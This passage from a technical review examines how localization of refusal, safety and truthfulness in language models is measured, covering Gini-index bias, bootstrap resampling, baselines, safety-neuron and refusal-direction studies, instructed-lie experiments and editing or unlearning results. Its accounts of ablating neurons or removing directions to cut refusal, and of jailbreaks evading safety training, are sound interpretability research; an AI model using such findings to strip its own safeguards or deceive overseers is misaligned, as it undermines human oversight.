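The maximum possible index rises with the number of subspaces, which can also affect a search for the best settings. In Huang and Hahn's search, one setting produced five or six subspaces per layer and had an average index of 0.57, while the winning setting produced 11 to 13 and averaged 0.71. Dividing each average by the maximum for its number of subspaces gives 0.70 and 0.78, so the difference in maximums accounts for almost half of the gap.

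Multiplying the index by N/(N − 1) raises its upper limit to 1. Economists use the same correction, which *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) traces to work by Jasso, Deltas and Davidson, because small samples of households tend to understate inequality in a large population. The 16 layers are all the model has, not a sample, so here the correction only changes the scale.

The correction is still useful for calculating the score to expect from noise. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) shows that the correction removes the bias exactly for gamma distributions, a family that includes squared Gaussian noise, but not for some other common distributions. The Gini score of squared Gaussian noise over 16 layers therefore averages 15/16 of 0.64, or 0.60.

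Individual results also vary widely around the average when N is small. For random splits, the corrected index has the same distribution as the average of N − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, so about 28 per cent of random four-way splits have an uncorrected index of at least 0.45, the value for the profile 70/10/10/10. That profile is therefore not enough to show that refusal is localized.

Too few prompts can cause a bias in the other direction. When the units are directions ranked by variance, Chun and colleagues find that the measured participation ratio roughly follows

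1/measured = 1/prompts + 1/neurons + 1/true,

provided that all three numbers are large and no prompt or neuron dominates. With 200 prompts, 4,096 neurons and a true value of 100, the measured value would be about 66. Activity would seem to occupy a third fewer directions than it really does.

### Resampling the prompts

A localization score should come with a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. Researchers draw prompts at random from their own set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size. They then redo the whole calculation, from the attribution to the final score. They repeat both steps many times to see how much the score varies.

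*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 Small exactly, without gradient estimates, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With 200 prompts, that would leave an error of about 3.5 per cent in the average effect of a typical connection. Gradient estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean. Even small changes in the effects can produce a different circuit, because the circuit is made by selecting the top connections.

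Across three models and three tasks, two circuits found from different resamples of the prompts shared on average 56 per cent of the connections that appeared in either. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if this overlap exceeds 80 per cent. A localization score might vary less than the circuit does, because it ignores which units are involved. If so, a stable score would be weak evidence that the right units had been found.

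Resampling also shows how large a difference between two scores must be to exceed sampling noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) resampled each test set of 200 prompts twice, measured the same circuit's faithfulness on both versions, and repeated this 2,000 times. It took the 95th percentile of the differences as a noise floor. The floor was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points for sequence-completion tasks and higher for some other tasks. The same procedure would work for the Gini index.

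But a bootstrap can't correct the bias that noise causes. If the errors in the example with ten real units come from the choice of prompts, resampling adds a second error of the same size to each measurement. The resampled Gini indices would cluster around 0.46, further from the true 0.999 than the original 0.48. With 10,000 units the interval would be very narrow, so the wrong result would look precise.

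Resampling also can't show how circuits would change if the prompts were worded differently. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts that all tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 80 per cent when they paraphrased prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. An average over two mechanisms can be stable even if no single prompt uses both.

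Pooling templates can change the localization score. If the model uses ten units for one template and ten different units for another, pooling the two gives an effective number of 20, although the model uses only ten at a time. Researchers should therefore compute the score for each template before pooling. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour altogether would still need the pooled number.

### Scoring only the top units

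Many studies select the units with the largest effects and then describe how concentrated the effects are. Doing both with the same data is circular. Take 10,000 units of pure noise and select the ten with the largest absolute values:

| Profile | Gini index |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 units | 0.41 |
| The top ten only | about 0.03 |
| All 10,000, with everything outside the top ten set to zero | above 0.999 |

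The last version scores as high as a network in which ten units actually carry the whole concept. A statement such as "the concept is in 0.1 per cent of neurons" has the same problem if the researchers decided in advance to keep 0.1 per cent.

Using a significance test instead of a fixed cutoff doesn't necessarily help. Testing each of 10,000 units at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 500 "concept neurons" from noise alone, unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

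Selection exaggerates the effects too. The top ten noise units average about 3.5 standard deviations, although their true effects are zero. Researchers can correct for this by selecting units with one half of the prompts and measuring their signed effects with the other half, where units selected from noise will have an average effect close to zero. To calculate what share of the concept the selected units carry, researchers also need the total effect of all units, measured on that second half.

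### Shuffled labels, random directions and untrained networks

The formulas for Gaussian noise give a rough idea of what to expect, but real errors are often correlated and differ in size. It is safer to run the whole procedure on a version of the problem from which the concept is missing. Researchers can do this in several ways, and each answers a different question:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What a higher real score suggests |
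|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The model and the prompts | The concentration depends on the difference between, say, harmful and harmless prompts |
| Random directions with a matched spectrum | How much variance the activations have along each axis | The concept's direction is unusual for this model |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the prompts | Training produced the concentration |
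| Control concept | The trained model and the method | The concentration is specific to this concept |

Shuffling labels is cheap. With eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, there are 12,870 ways to assign the labels, and a researcher can recompute the score for a random selection of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the formula for turning the results into a p-value:

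p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of baseline runs. With 20 runs the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so 100 or more is better.

Researchers can also shuffle the weights. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) used the Gini index to measure how strongly the weights of a network trained on modular arithmetic concentrate on a few frequencies. The index was more than three times as high as for fixed random frequencies, and shuffling the trained weights lowered it to the level of a random network.

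That random level was near zero rather than 0.41, possibly because many weights contribute to each frequency. If every unit's value is a sum of 128 squared errors, for example, the sums are nearly equal and noise scores only 0.07. The right baseline depends on the whole procedure, so a baseline from another study may be far off.

Random directions need to match the spectrum of the activations, because activations vary much more along some axes than others. In the study by Acharya and colleagues, random directions accounted for most of the Gini deviation.

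Untrained networks are a tougher baseline than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis seemed to find responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. The paper reports on probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using each layer of BERT, an older language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When probes were trained to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. Much of the information is already in the words, and random layers preserve it.

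Comparing scores with a baseline can change a profile's shape as well as its level. In a third test, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The initial token vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance. When the researchers kept those vectors but randomized all the layers, the figure was still about 38 per cent at the last layer. The trained model was clearly better by its final layers. The improvement over random layers is greatest towards the end, whereas raw probe scores would make geography look spread over the whole network.

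An untrained network is a much better baseline for probes than for causal effects on behaviour. It doesn't refuse anything, for example, so ablation can't reduce refusal.

### Control concepts

A control concept is an unrelated concept that researchers measure in the same model with the same method. It is perhaps the most useful baseline for safety claims, because those claims usually imply that refusal or deception is special.

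In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) compared refusal with two controls, capital cities and subject-verb agreement. For each, they took the 200 MLP neurons whose average activation differed most between two sets of prompts and counted how many were in the last three layers. For refusal, the two sets were harmful and harmless requests. They measured base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruct models, which have had further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

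| Top 200 neurons in the last three layers | Refusal | Capitals | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 87.0% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 82.0% | 89.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 58.0% | 68.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 72.5% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

The last three of Llama's 16 layers contain about 19 per cent of its neurons but 87 per cent of the top 200 refusal neurons, which looks like strong evidence that refusal is localized. If each layer's share is its fraction of those 200 neurons, the Gini index over layers must be at least 0.87 − 0.19 = 0.68.

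But the index is also at least 0.68 for capitals and 0.64 for subject-verb agreement. Refusal and capitals differ by only one neuron, 174 compared with 173. The base model already has 82 per cent of its top refusal neurons in the late layers, so most of the concentration was there before the model learned to refuse. Herring and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and describe late concentration as a general property of how these models distinguish kinds of content.

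A high localization score may partly come from the method, because ranking neurons by raw differences in activation favours layers where activations are large, whatever the concept. Dividing each difference by the neuron's usual variation and ranking again would test this. Neither ranking measures the neurons' causal effects.

Subtracting the average of the two controls leaves 2.5 percentage points for refusal in the Llama instruct model and −5 in the Qwen one. With only 200 neurons and apparently eight prompts in each set, neither difference is convincing.

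The percentages are similar for the base and instruct models, but further training replaced most of the top 200 refusal neurons. Only 17 of the 200 in the Llama instruct model were also among the base model's 200, and only 28 in Qwen. A score that satisfies anonymity can't detect this change.

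## How localized refusal and deception appear under different measures

Some researchers trace a language model's safety behaviour to about 0.01 per cent of its neurons and others to about 5 per cent, while one group concludes that it isn't localized at all. They disagree less about the networks than these findings suggest, because they count different units, measure different effects and use different cutoffs.

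### Safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of the same model, one trained only to follow instructions and one with additional safety training. They ranked the MLP neurons by how much each one's activation differed between the versions while the model wrote responses. Then they ran the version without safety training and, at every token, replaced the top-ranked neurons' activations with those from the safety-trained version. Replacing the activations of 20,000 neurons recovered over 90 per cent of the safety score. Doing the same with random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

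Those 20,000 neurons are 5.7 per cent of the total in Llama-2-7B, 4.4 per cent in Mistral-7B and 2.9 per cent in Gemma-7B, and the percentages differ only because the models differ in size. The 90 per cent figure depends on the baseline. On the main benchmark, where lower scores are safer, the safety-trained Gemma scored −13.6 and the patched one −12.6, or 93 per cent of the safety-trained score. But Gemma already scored −8.2 before patching, so patching closed 4.4 points of a 5.4-point gap, or 81 per cent. Across three models and four benchmarks, the fraction of the gap closed ranges from 67 to 104 per cent. The safety training could only rescale MLP activations, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would put part of the behaviour in attention heads.

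*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* uses a much stricter test and reports 48 to 130 safety neurons per model. The researchers started with about a million units, including attention outputs and two separate units for each MLP neuron. A simple classifier produced a shortlist, and they tested up to 500 units from it by setting each to its average value on harmless prompts. A unit counted only if this change reduced the likelihood of refusal significantly more than the same change to control neurons. They then silenced the confirmed units and repeated the search twice to find backups.

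In one model, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. In Gemma-4-31B, they found 64, 29 and 30, so a fourth round would probably have found more, and the published counts are best read as lower bounds.

The effect of ablating these neurons can depend heavily on the test prompts. Ablating the 48 neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B lowered its refusal rate by 33 percentage points on prompts like those used in the search, by 21 on another dataset, and by 87 on a set of requests that most of the models refuse. In Qwen3.5-9B, ablating 100 neurons lowered the refusal rate by only 7.5 to 9 points on all three sets of prompts.

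The same search found 0 to 9 neurons for refusals prompted by harmful images. The researchers conclude that image safety is less localized than text safety, although reading the count as an effective number would suggest that it is far more localized. In one model, ablating the single image neuron lowered refusals by 40 points on images like those used in the search but did not lower them on other images. A count of significant neurons can be low because only a few neurons produce the effect, or because the effect is spread across so many that no single neuron is significant.

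In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how reliably their activations distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. They note that almost every neuron differs statistically between the two kinds of prompt, which leaves no natural cutoff, so they took the top 2,500, or 0.23 per cent of the units in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the selected neurons are in the middle and upper layers, and very few are in the early ones.

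Holding these neurons at values typical of harmful prompts made models refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 33.1 to 0.3 per cent, although the model then also refused 31 per cent of harmless requests. Using the top 1,000 neurons cut the success rate to 1.1 per cent, and using 10,811 neurons chosen by an older method cut it to 0.1 per cent. Sets of neurons of very different sizes can therefore be used to trigger refusal, and we can't tell from any of them how many neurons the model normally uses to refuse.

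In *NeuronTune*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B affects the probability of a safe response when a jailbreak accompanies a harmful question. They used integrated gradients, a form of gradient attribution that averages the gradient as an activation moves from one value to another. The top 2,000 neurons included some from each of the 32 layers, and Pan and colleagues concluded that safety is "not localized".

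### How these findings can all hold

The layer counts in *Tripwire* and *NeuronTune* look similar, although the papers' conclusions differ. For Llama-3.1-8B, the *Tripwire* counts peak in layers 12 to 16 and the *NeuronTune* counts near layer 13. Finding neurons in every layer is weak evidence of an even spread, because 2,000 neurons would average about 62 per layer, and a layer where they were a tenth as common would almost certainly still have at least one. If eight layers split 1,500 of the neurons equally and the other 24 split the remaining 500 equally, every layer would have at least 20, yet the Gini index over layers would be 0.50.

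Where a concept appears to be located can depend on the quantity measured. At least eight of the top ten safety neurons that Chen and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B are in layers 26 to 30, whereas the counts in *Tripwire* for Llama-2 peak in layers 12 to 16. This may be partly because raw activation differences favour layers with large activations, as with the late-layer control concepts, while the ranking in *Tripwire* ignores scale. The two Llama-2 models also had different safety training, which may also contribute to the difference.

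The neuron counts are also compatible. For example, in a network the size of Llama-2-7B, with 352,256 MLP neurons, the top 100 could carry 20 per cent of refusal, the next 19,900 70 per cent, and the rest 10 per cent, with each group's share split equally among its neurons.

| Summary of this one profile | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the top 100 neurons | 20% |
| Share of the top 2,000 | 27% |
| Share of the top 20,000 | 90% |
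| Participation ratio | 2,350 |
| exp(H) | 20,400 |
| Gini index | 0.85 |

If the effects are additive, one researcher would correctly report that ablating the top 100 neurons (0.03 per cent) noticeably reduces refusal, and another would correctly report that restoring the top 20,000 (5.7 per cent) recovers 90 per cent of it.

The overlap between two lists also depends on their length. Chen and colleagues found that about 15,000 of their 20,000 safety neurons were also among the top neurons for helpfulness, while Pan and colleagues found at most 104 neurons on both their safety and utility lists. Two random lists of 20,000 neurons from Llama-2-7B would share about 1,140, and two random lists of 2,000 from Llama-3.1-8B would share about nine. Both overlaps are roughly 12 or 13 times what chance would produce, so the two papers disagree less about entanglement than it appears from the raw counts.

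The measures also differ in which concept they capture. *Minionese* describes research that reads a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction just after it. Some jailbreaks suppress only the refusal. A ranking based on harmful and benign prompts may mainly find neurons that recognize harm, while a test based on the first word of the response finds neurons that help start a refusal. Chen and colleagues measured a third thing, the safety of the whole response.

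### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made the strongest claim of localization. It reported that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal, which is as localized as a concept can be when the units are directions.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for "concept cones". A cone contains every direction formed by adding non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular directions, and each direction in the cone has to control refusal. They tested 256 directions sampled from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in all their models, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

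In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the Gini index barely changes, from 0.9998 when one direction carries a concept to 0.9988 when five carry it equally. The effective number of directions rises from 1 to 5, which is much easier to interpret. But it is calculated from each direction's share of the concept, and a cone doesn't provide shares. If removing any one of five directions stops most refusals, the five effects add up to far more than the total effect, and dividing each by their sum gives every direction 20 per cent, whatever the model does internally.

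In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of refusals. They computed directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete requests and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions are geometrically distinct, as the researchers say, but they overlap and are not independent.

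Suppose eleven directions each have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Their shared axis accounts for 6/11 of the total squared length, or 55 per cent, and each of ten other axes accounts for 4.5 per cent. The participation ratio is 3.1 and exp(H) is 5.7, so "one direction" and "eleven directions" are both poor summaries.

Results also depend on whether a direction is added or removed. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma-2-9B at the reported strength made it refuse at least 92 per cent of harmful requests, but also at least 93 per cent of benign ones. Results at lower strengths were broadly similar, and Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob. However, on a mixed set of harmful requests, removing one category's direction reversed between 0 and 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 81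 per cent.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of 30 to 50 per cent for non-safety categories. Both tests still suggest that refusal has several components with a large common part. Their sparse autoencoder analysis also found a small core of features shared by the categories and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few, supporting this view.

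*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* also counts directions, and concludes that text safety needs about five and image safety at least 50. The researchers removed the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs, and compared the result with random directions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the refusal rate fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions | Images, beyond random |
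|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 | 28 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image effect keeps growing up to 50 directions, but after subtracting the random baseline, the first direction produces 25 of the 28 points. The conclusion that image safety is spread over many directions therefore looks doubtful for this model. The effect also grew between 5 and 50 directions in three other models, but the researchers report a random baseline only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

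Removing the five directions found for text lowered refusal by only 5 points, so the figure of five describes where a small effect levels off, not how many directions carry refusal. The researchers removed directions at one layer, which may explain much of the contrast with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who removed theirs at every layer.

Some single-direction claims concern only whether a classifier can read the concept. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) chose the layer where safe and unsafe prompts were easiest to separate and fitted one direction there, separately for each domain and each of 16 languages. Every test used one direction by design, so the results don't show how many directions the model would need for all the domains and languages together.

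### Truth neurons

The counts for truthfulness depend even more on the researchers' thresholds. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common false answers. They gave the model one correct and one incorrect option for each question, and searched for neurons using only the questions it answered correctly. They used integrated gradients to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the model choosing the correct option over the incorrect one, then kept the neurons that stood out in at least 40 per cent of the questions.

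They hand-tuned the threshold for how much a neuron had to stand out, separately for each model. If it was too high, ablating the few neurons that passed did little, and if it was too low, the model stopped following instructions properly. The number of neurons listed for each model therefore partly reflects this tuning.

| Model | Truth neurons | Accuracy before ablation | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
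| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% | 43.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1% | 50.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9% | 49.4% |

Guessing between the two options would give 50 per cent accuracy. OLMo-2-7B, which has by far the longest list of neurons, scored barely above that before ablation, so its measured truthfulness had little room to fall. Three other models fell to about the level of guessing, which could mean either that they lost all truthfulness or that they could no longer compare two options. In OLMo-2-7B, ablation also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general exam with four options per question, from 51 to 28 per cent, so some of those 655 neurons clearly affect more than truthfulness. Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence for truth neurons because its accuracy fell well below 50 per cent,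 which means it chose the wrong answers more often than the right ones.

A short list of neurons may also be one of many that work equally well. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons predict whether a model will give a false answer. The method trains a classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. It selected between 4 and 10 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, depending on the dataset. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, such a classifier tends to keep one and drop the rest.

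Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had dropped. With a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons. Suppressing nine of the selected neurons had a small causal effect, reducing accuracy on trivia questions by 2.4 percentage points. The criticism doesn't apply directly to truth neurons, because Li, Cao and colleagues didn't select them with a sparse classifier, but the same checks would be useful there.

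### Instructed lies and the "honesty subspace"

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements were true, using a neutral prompt, one that called the model honest, and one that called it dishonest and told it to assess the statement incorrectly. They measured how much each sparse autoencoder feature's average activation changed between the honest and dishonest prompts.

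They plotted the two features that changed most in each of several layers. In layers 16 and 32 of Llama, these features clearly separated the two conditions, and the researchers concluded that a few features define a compact "honesty subspace". But the top two features would look compact however many others had changed. If two features changed by 10 each and 2,000 others by 0.1 each, the two would stand out in any plot but account for only 9 per cent of the total change.

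In the same study, the overlap between the sets of active features falls sharply in layers 10 to 16, which suggests a wider change. However, the threshold for "active" is so low that it includes very weak features. Long and colleagues didn't test whether changing the two features would make the model honest.

The models didn't always lie when instructed to. Llama still gave the correct answer for 10 per cent of simple statements and 30 per cent of a more varied collection. Gemma did so for 43 per cent of the varied collection. The "deceptive" condition therefore contains many true answers, and the profile compares two instructions more than it compares lies with honest answers. A feature that responds only to the word "dishonest" could rank near the top. Comparing false and true answers given under the same dishonest prompt would help to separate the effect of lying from the effect of the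 instruction.

*Truth Neurons* doesn't measure deception, since choosing a wrong answer requires no intent to mislead. An instructed lie is closer to deception, but it may involve little more than swapping "True" for "False" near the end of the computation. In strategic deception, a model misleads someone to achieve its own goal, and it may have to keep track of both that goal and what the other person believes. This could easily involve more units and produce a more distributed profile, but neither study tests it. The hidden-goal denials that Hollinsworth and colleagues used are a better example of this, although detecting those lies accurately doesn't reveal each unit's share either.

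### Which verdicts would change

| Study | Unit | Quantity | Summary used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neuron | Activation change after safety training | Safety recovered by the top 20,000 | Sparse |
| *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, text | MLP or attention unit | Drop in refusal probability | Number of significant units | Localized |
| The same study, images | Direction | Drop in refusal rate | Number removed before the effect levels off | Diffuse |
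| Zhao and colleagues | MLP unit | Separation of harmful and benign prompts | Layer counts of the top 2,500 | Concentrated in middle and upper layers |
| Pan and colleagues | MLP neuron | Integrated gradients | Layer counts of the top 2,000 | Not localized |
| Arditi and colleagues | Direction | Change in refusal rate | Effect of one direction | Single direction |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Direction | Control over refusal | Largest working cone | Up to five dimensions |
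| Joad and colleagues | Direction | Activation difference | Pairwise cosines | Distinct directions, shared core |
| *Truth Neurons* | MLP or attention neuron | Integrated gradients | Number above tuned thresholds | Small subset |
| Cavus and colleagues | MLP neuron | Classifier weight | Number of nonzero weights | Sparse but not unique |
| Long and colleagues | Learned feature | Activation change | Top two features per layer | Compact subspace |

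Pan and colleagues' conclusion would probably change under a Gini index over layers, because their counts have clear peaks. A result described as a "single direction" could be described as "distributed" if the units were neurons. For images, the label "diffuse" is doubtful in the one model with a random baseline. The dispute over how many refusal directions there are is easier to settle, because Joad and colleagues published all the pairwise cosines for Gemma, from which anyone can calculate an effective number of directions.

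Chen and colleagues plotted safety against the number of patched neurons, so readers can choose a target other than 90 per cent. The published results for *Tripwire*, *Truth Neurons* and the honesty subspace describe the selected units but not how much of the total effect lies outside them, so calculating a Gini index, an entropy or a top-k share would require rerunning the experiments.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* withholds the positions of its neurons because an attacker could use them. That is a good reason to keep the positions private, but the standard localization scores don't need them. By the anonymity axiom, a sorted list of effects without labels is enough to compute every score over individual neurons, and it wouldn't tell an attacker which neurons to target.

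## What localization scores say about editing

The hope that a localized concept will be easy to edit rests on two assumptions: that the units carrying the concept are also the best ones to edit, and that an edit does less damage when fewer units carry the concept. Researchers have tested the first assumption repeatedly since 2023, with mixed results, but have studied the second much less.

Most of the tests use facts, such as which city a university is in, because it is easy to check whether a model has forgotten one. The results may not apply to refusal or deception.

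### Causal tracing and edit success

Much of the early work on editing facts relied on causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Researchers give a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". They then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" is recovered. If most of it is, the fact seems to be stored in those layers.

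ROME, an editing method, rewrites a fact by slightly changing the output weights of one MLP layer. Its designers chose the layer from tracing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit works better at a layer where tracing locates the particular fact being edited. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and used ROME to replace each fact with a falsehood at each of nine layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

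The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

This comparison left very little variance for tracing to explain. ROME averaged over 96 per cent success at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at that layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. That maximum came from an artificial task that copies the set-up of causal tracing, in which the edit has to make the model answer correctly despite a noisy prompt. For erasing a fact,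 which is much closer to what safety researchers want, tracing added at most 0.3 points.

An edit can apparently work at a layer where tracing detects nothing because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

They also checked whether tracing was a better guide when its effects were concentrated, and found that it wasn't. They picked out 74 facts for which at most three other layers reached half of the strongest layer's effect. For these facts, the choice of layer explained 92.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 92.9 per cent.

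The rule for picking these facts could exclude a fact stored entirely in one middle layer. Each tracing measurement restored five neighbouring layers at once, so if effects add up, such a fact would register equally at five layers and fail the test for concentration. The analysis also compares layers within the group of 74 facts, so it doesn't show whether those facts were easier to edit than the other 578, which a localization score would have to predict.

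Researchers still use concentrated tracing effects to decide where to edit. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts, found that the effects were concentrated in a run of neighbouring layers, and so edited those layers. They may well be good layers to edit, since some layers are much better than others on average, but the GPT-J results give little reason to think that they are good because the effects are concentrated there.

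### Edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness instead of individual facts. They started with an existing method that trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, to tell true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model writes, shifts their activations along the average difference between those for true and false answers.

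Pushing the selected heads made the model's answers truthful and informative far more often than pushing 16 random heads did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, over 16 random sets). But this may not mean that the selected heads are better places to edit, because the method computes both the probe accuracies and the pushes from the same activations. A head with an inaccurate probe gets a noisy push, which may do little even if a better push at that head would work.

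Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits, optimizing the direction and strength of the push at each chosen set of heads so that the model was more likely to give true answers than false ones. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as tuning the output weights of all the heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these matched full tuning, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

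If those 24 heads are representative, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads could each control truthfulness alone, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from 70 to 430. A probe-based profile could therefore identify only a few heads even though hundreds of others would work equally well for editing.

This result applies more to steering a model than to removing a concept from it. A trained edit can add something new to a head that previously had nothing to do with truthfulness, so deleting that head wouldn't necessarily make the model less truthful.

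### Facts planted in known weights

An edit at a supposed location may do no better than one elsewhere simply because the localization method found the wrong place. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by choosing where the knowledge would be stored. They first trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on nine tenths of a set of questions about fictitious authors, letting every weight change. They then taught each model the remaining tenth while allowing changes only in a random 10 per cent of the MLP neurons' value vectors.

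If we measure shares by weight change, this knowledge is highly localized by construction. Its Gini index over the value vectors is at least 0.9, and its Theil index is at least 2.3.

Lee and colleagues then applied four unlearning methods, either to the vectors that held the knowledge or to a different random 10 per cent of the vectors. They compared the two locations in both models on two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and none of the 16 comparisons had a p-value below 0.3. With only five runs per comparison, they could have missed a small advantage. But on one of the measures, which runs from 0 to 1, the average difference was never more than 0.007.

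They also tested three existing localization methods on models trained in the ordinary way. Updating random value vectors gave a better trade-off than updating the vectors that any of these methods selected.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts more precisely and reached a more favourable conclusion about localization. The facts were personal details of synthetic people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. They then tried to remove the facts about people from three of the groups while keeping those about people from the other three.

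They first tried giving each group 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, but the models didn't memorize enough of the details, so there is a limit to how localized the knowledge can be, at least in this set-up.

To measure whether an unlearning method finds the right weights, Boglioni and colleagues use an AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the target groups gets a higher score for change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. They tried several ways of scoring change and kept whichever made each method look best. They also built a method called OracleGrad, which knows the location and can change only the right weights. The results for email addresses were:

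| Method | AUC, 1B model | Target tokens still recalled, 1B model | Change in MMLU score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

No existing method had an AUC above 0.516 for any of the four kinds of personal detail at either model size. SimNPO made the 1B model forget most of the email addresses, but it changed weights almost indiscriminately. In the 7B model, it also severely damaged general knowledge.

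OracleGrad's high AUC is expected, because the method was given the answer. To test whether the edits last, Boglioni and colleagues retrained each edited model to answer questions about people outside the experiment, then prompted it 200 times for each of 100 people whose details it had been edited to forget. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licences. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers at all from the 7B model, although its AUC there was 0.500.

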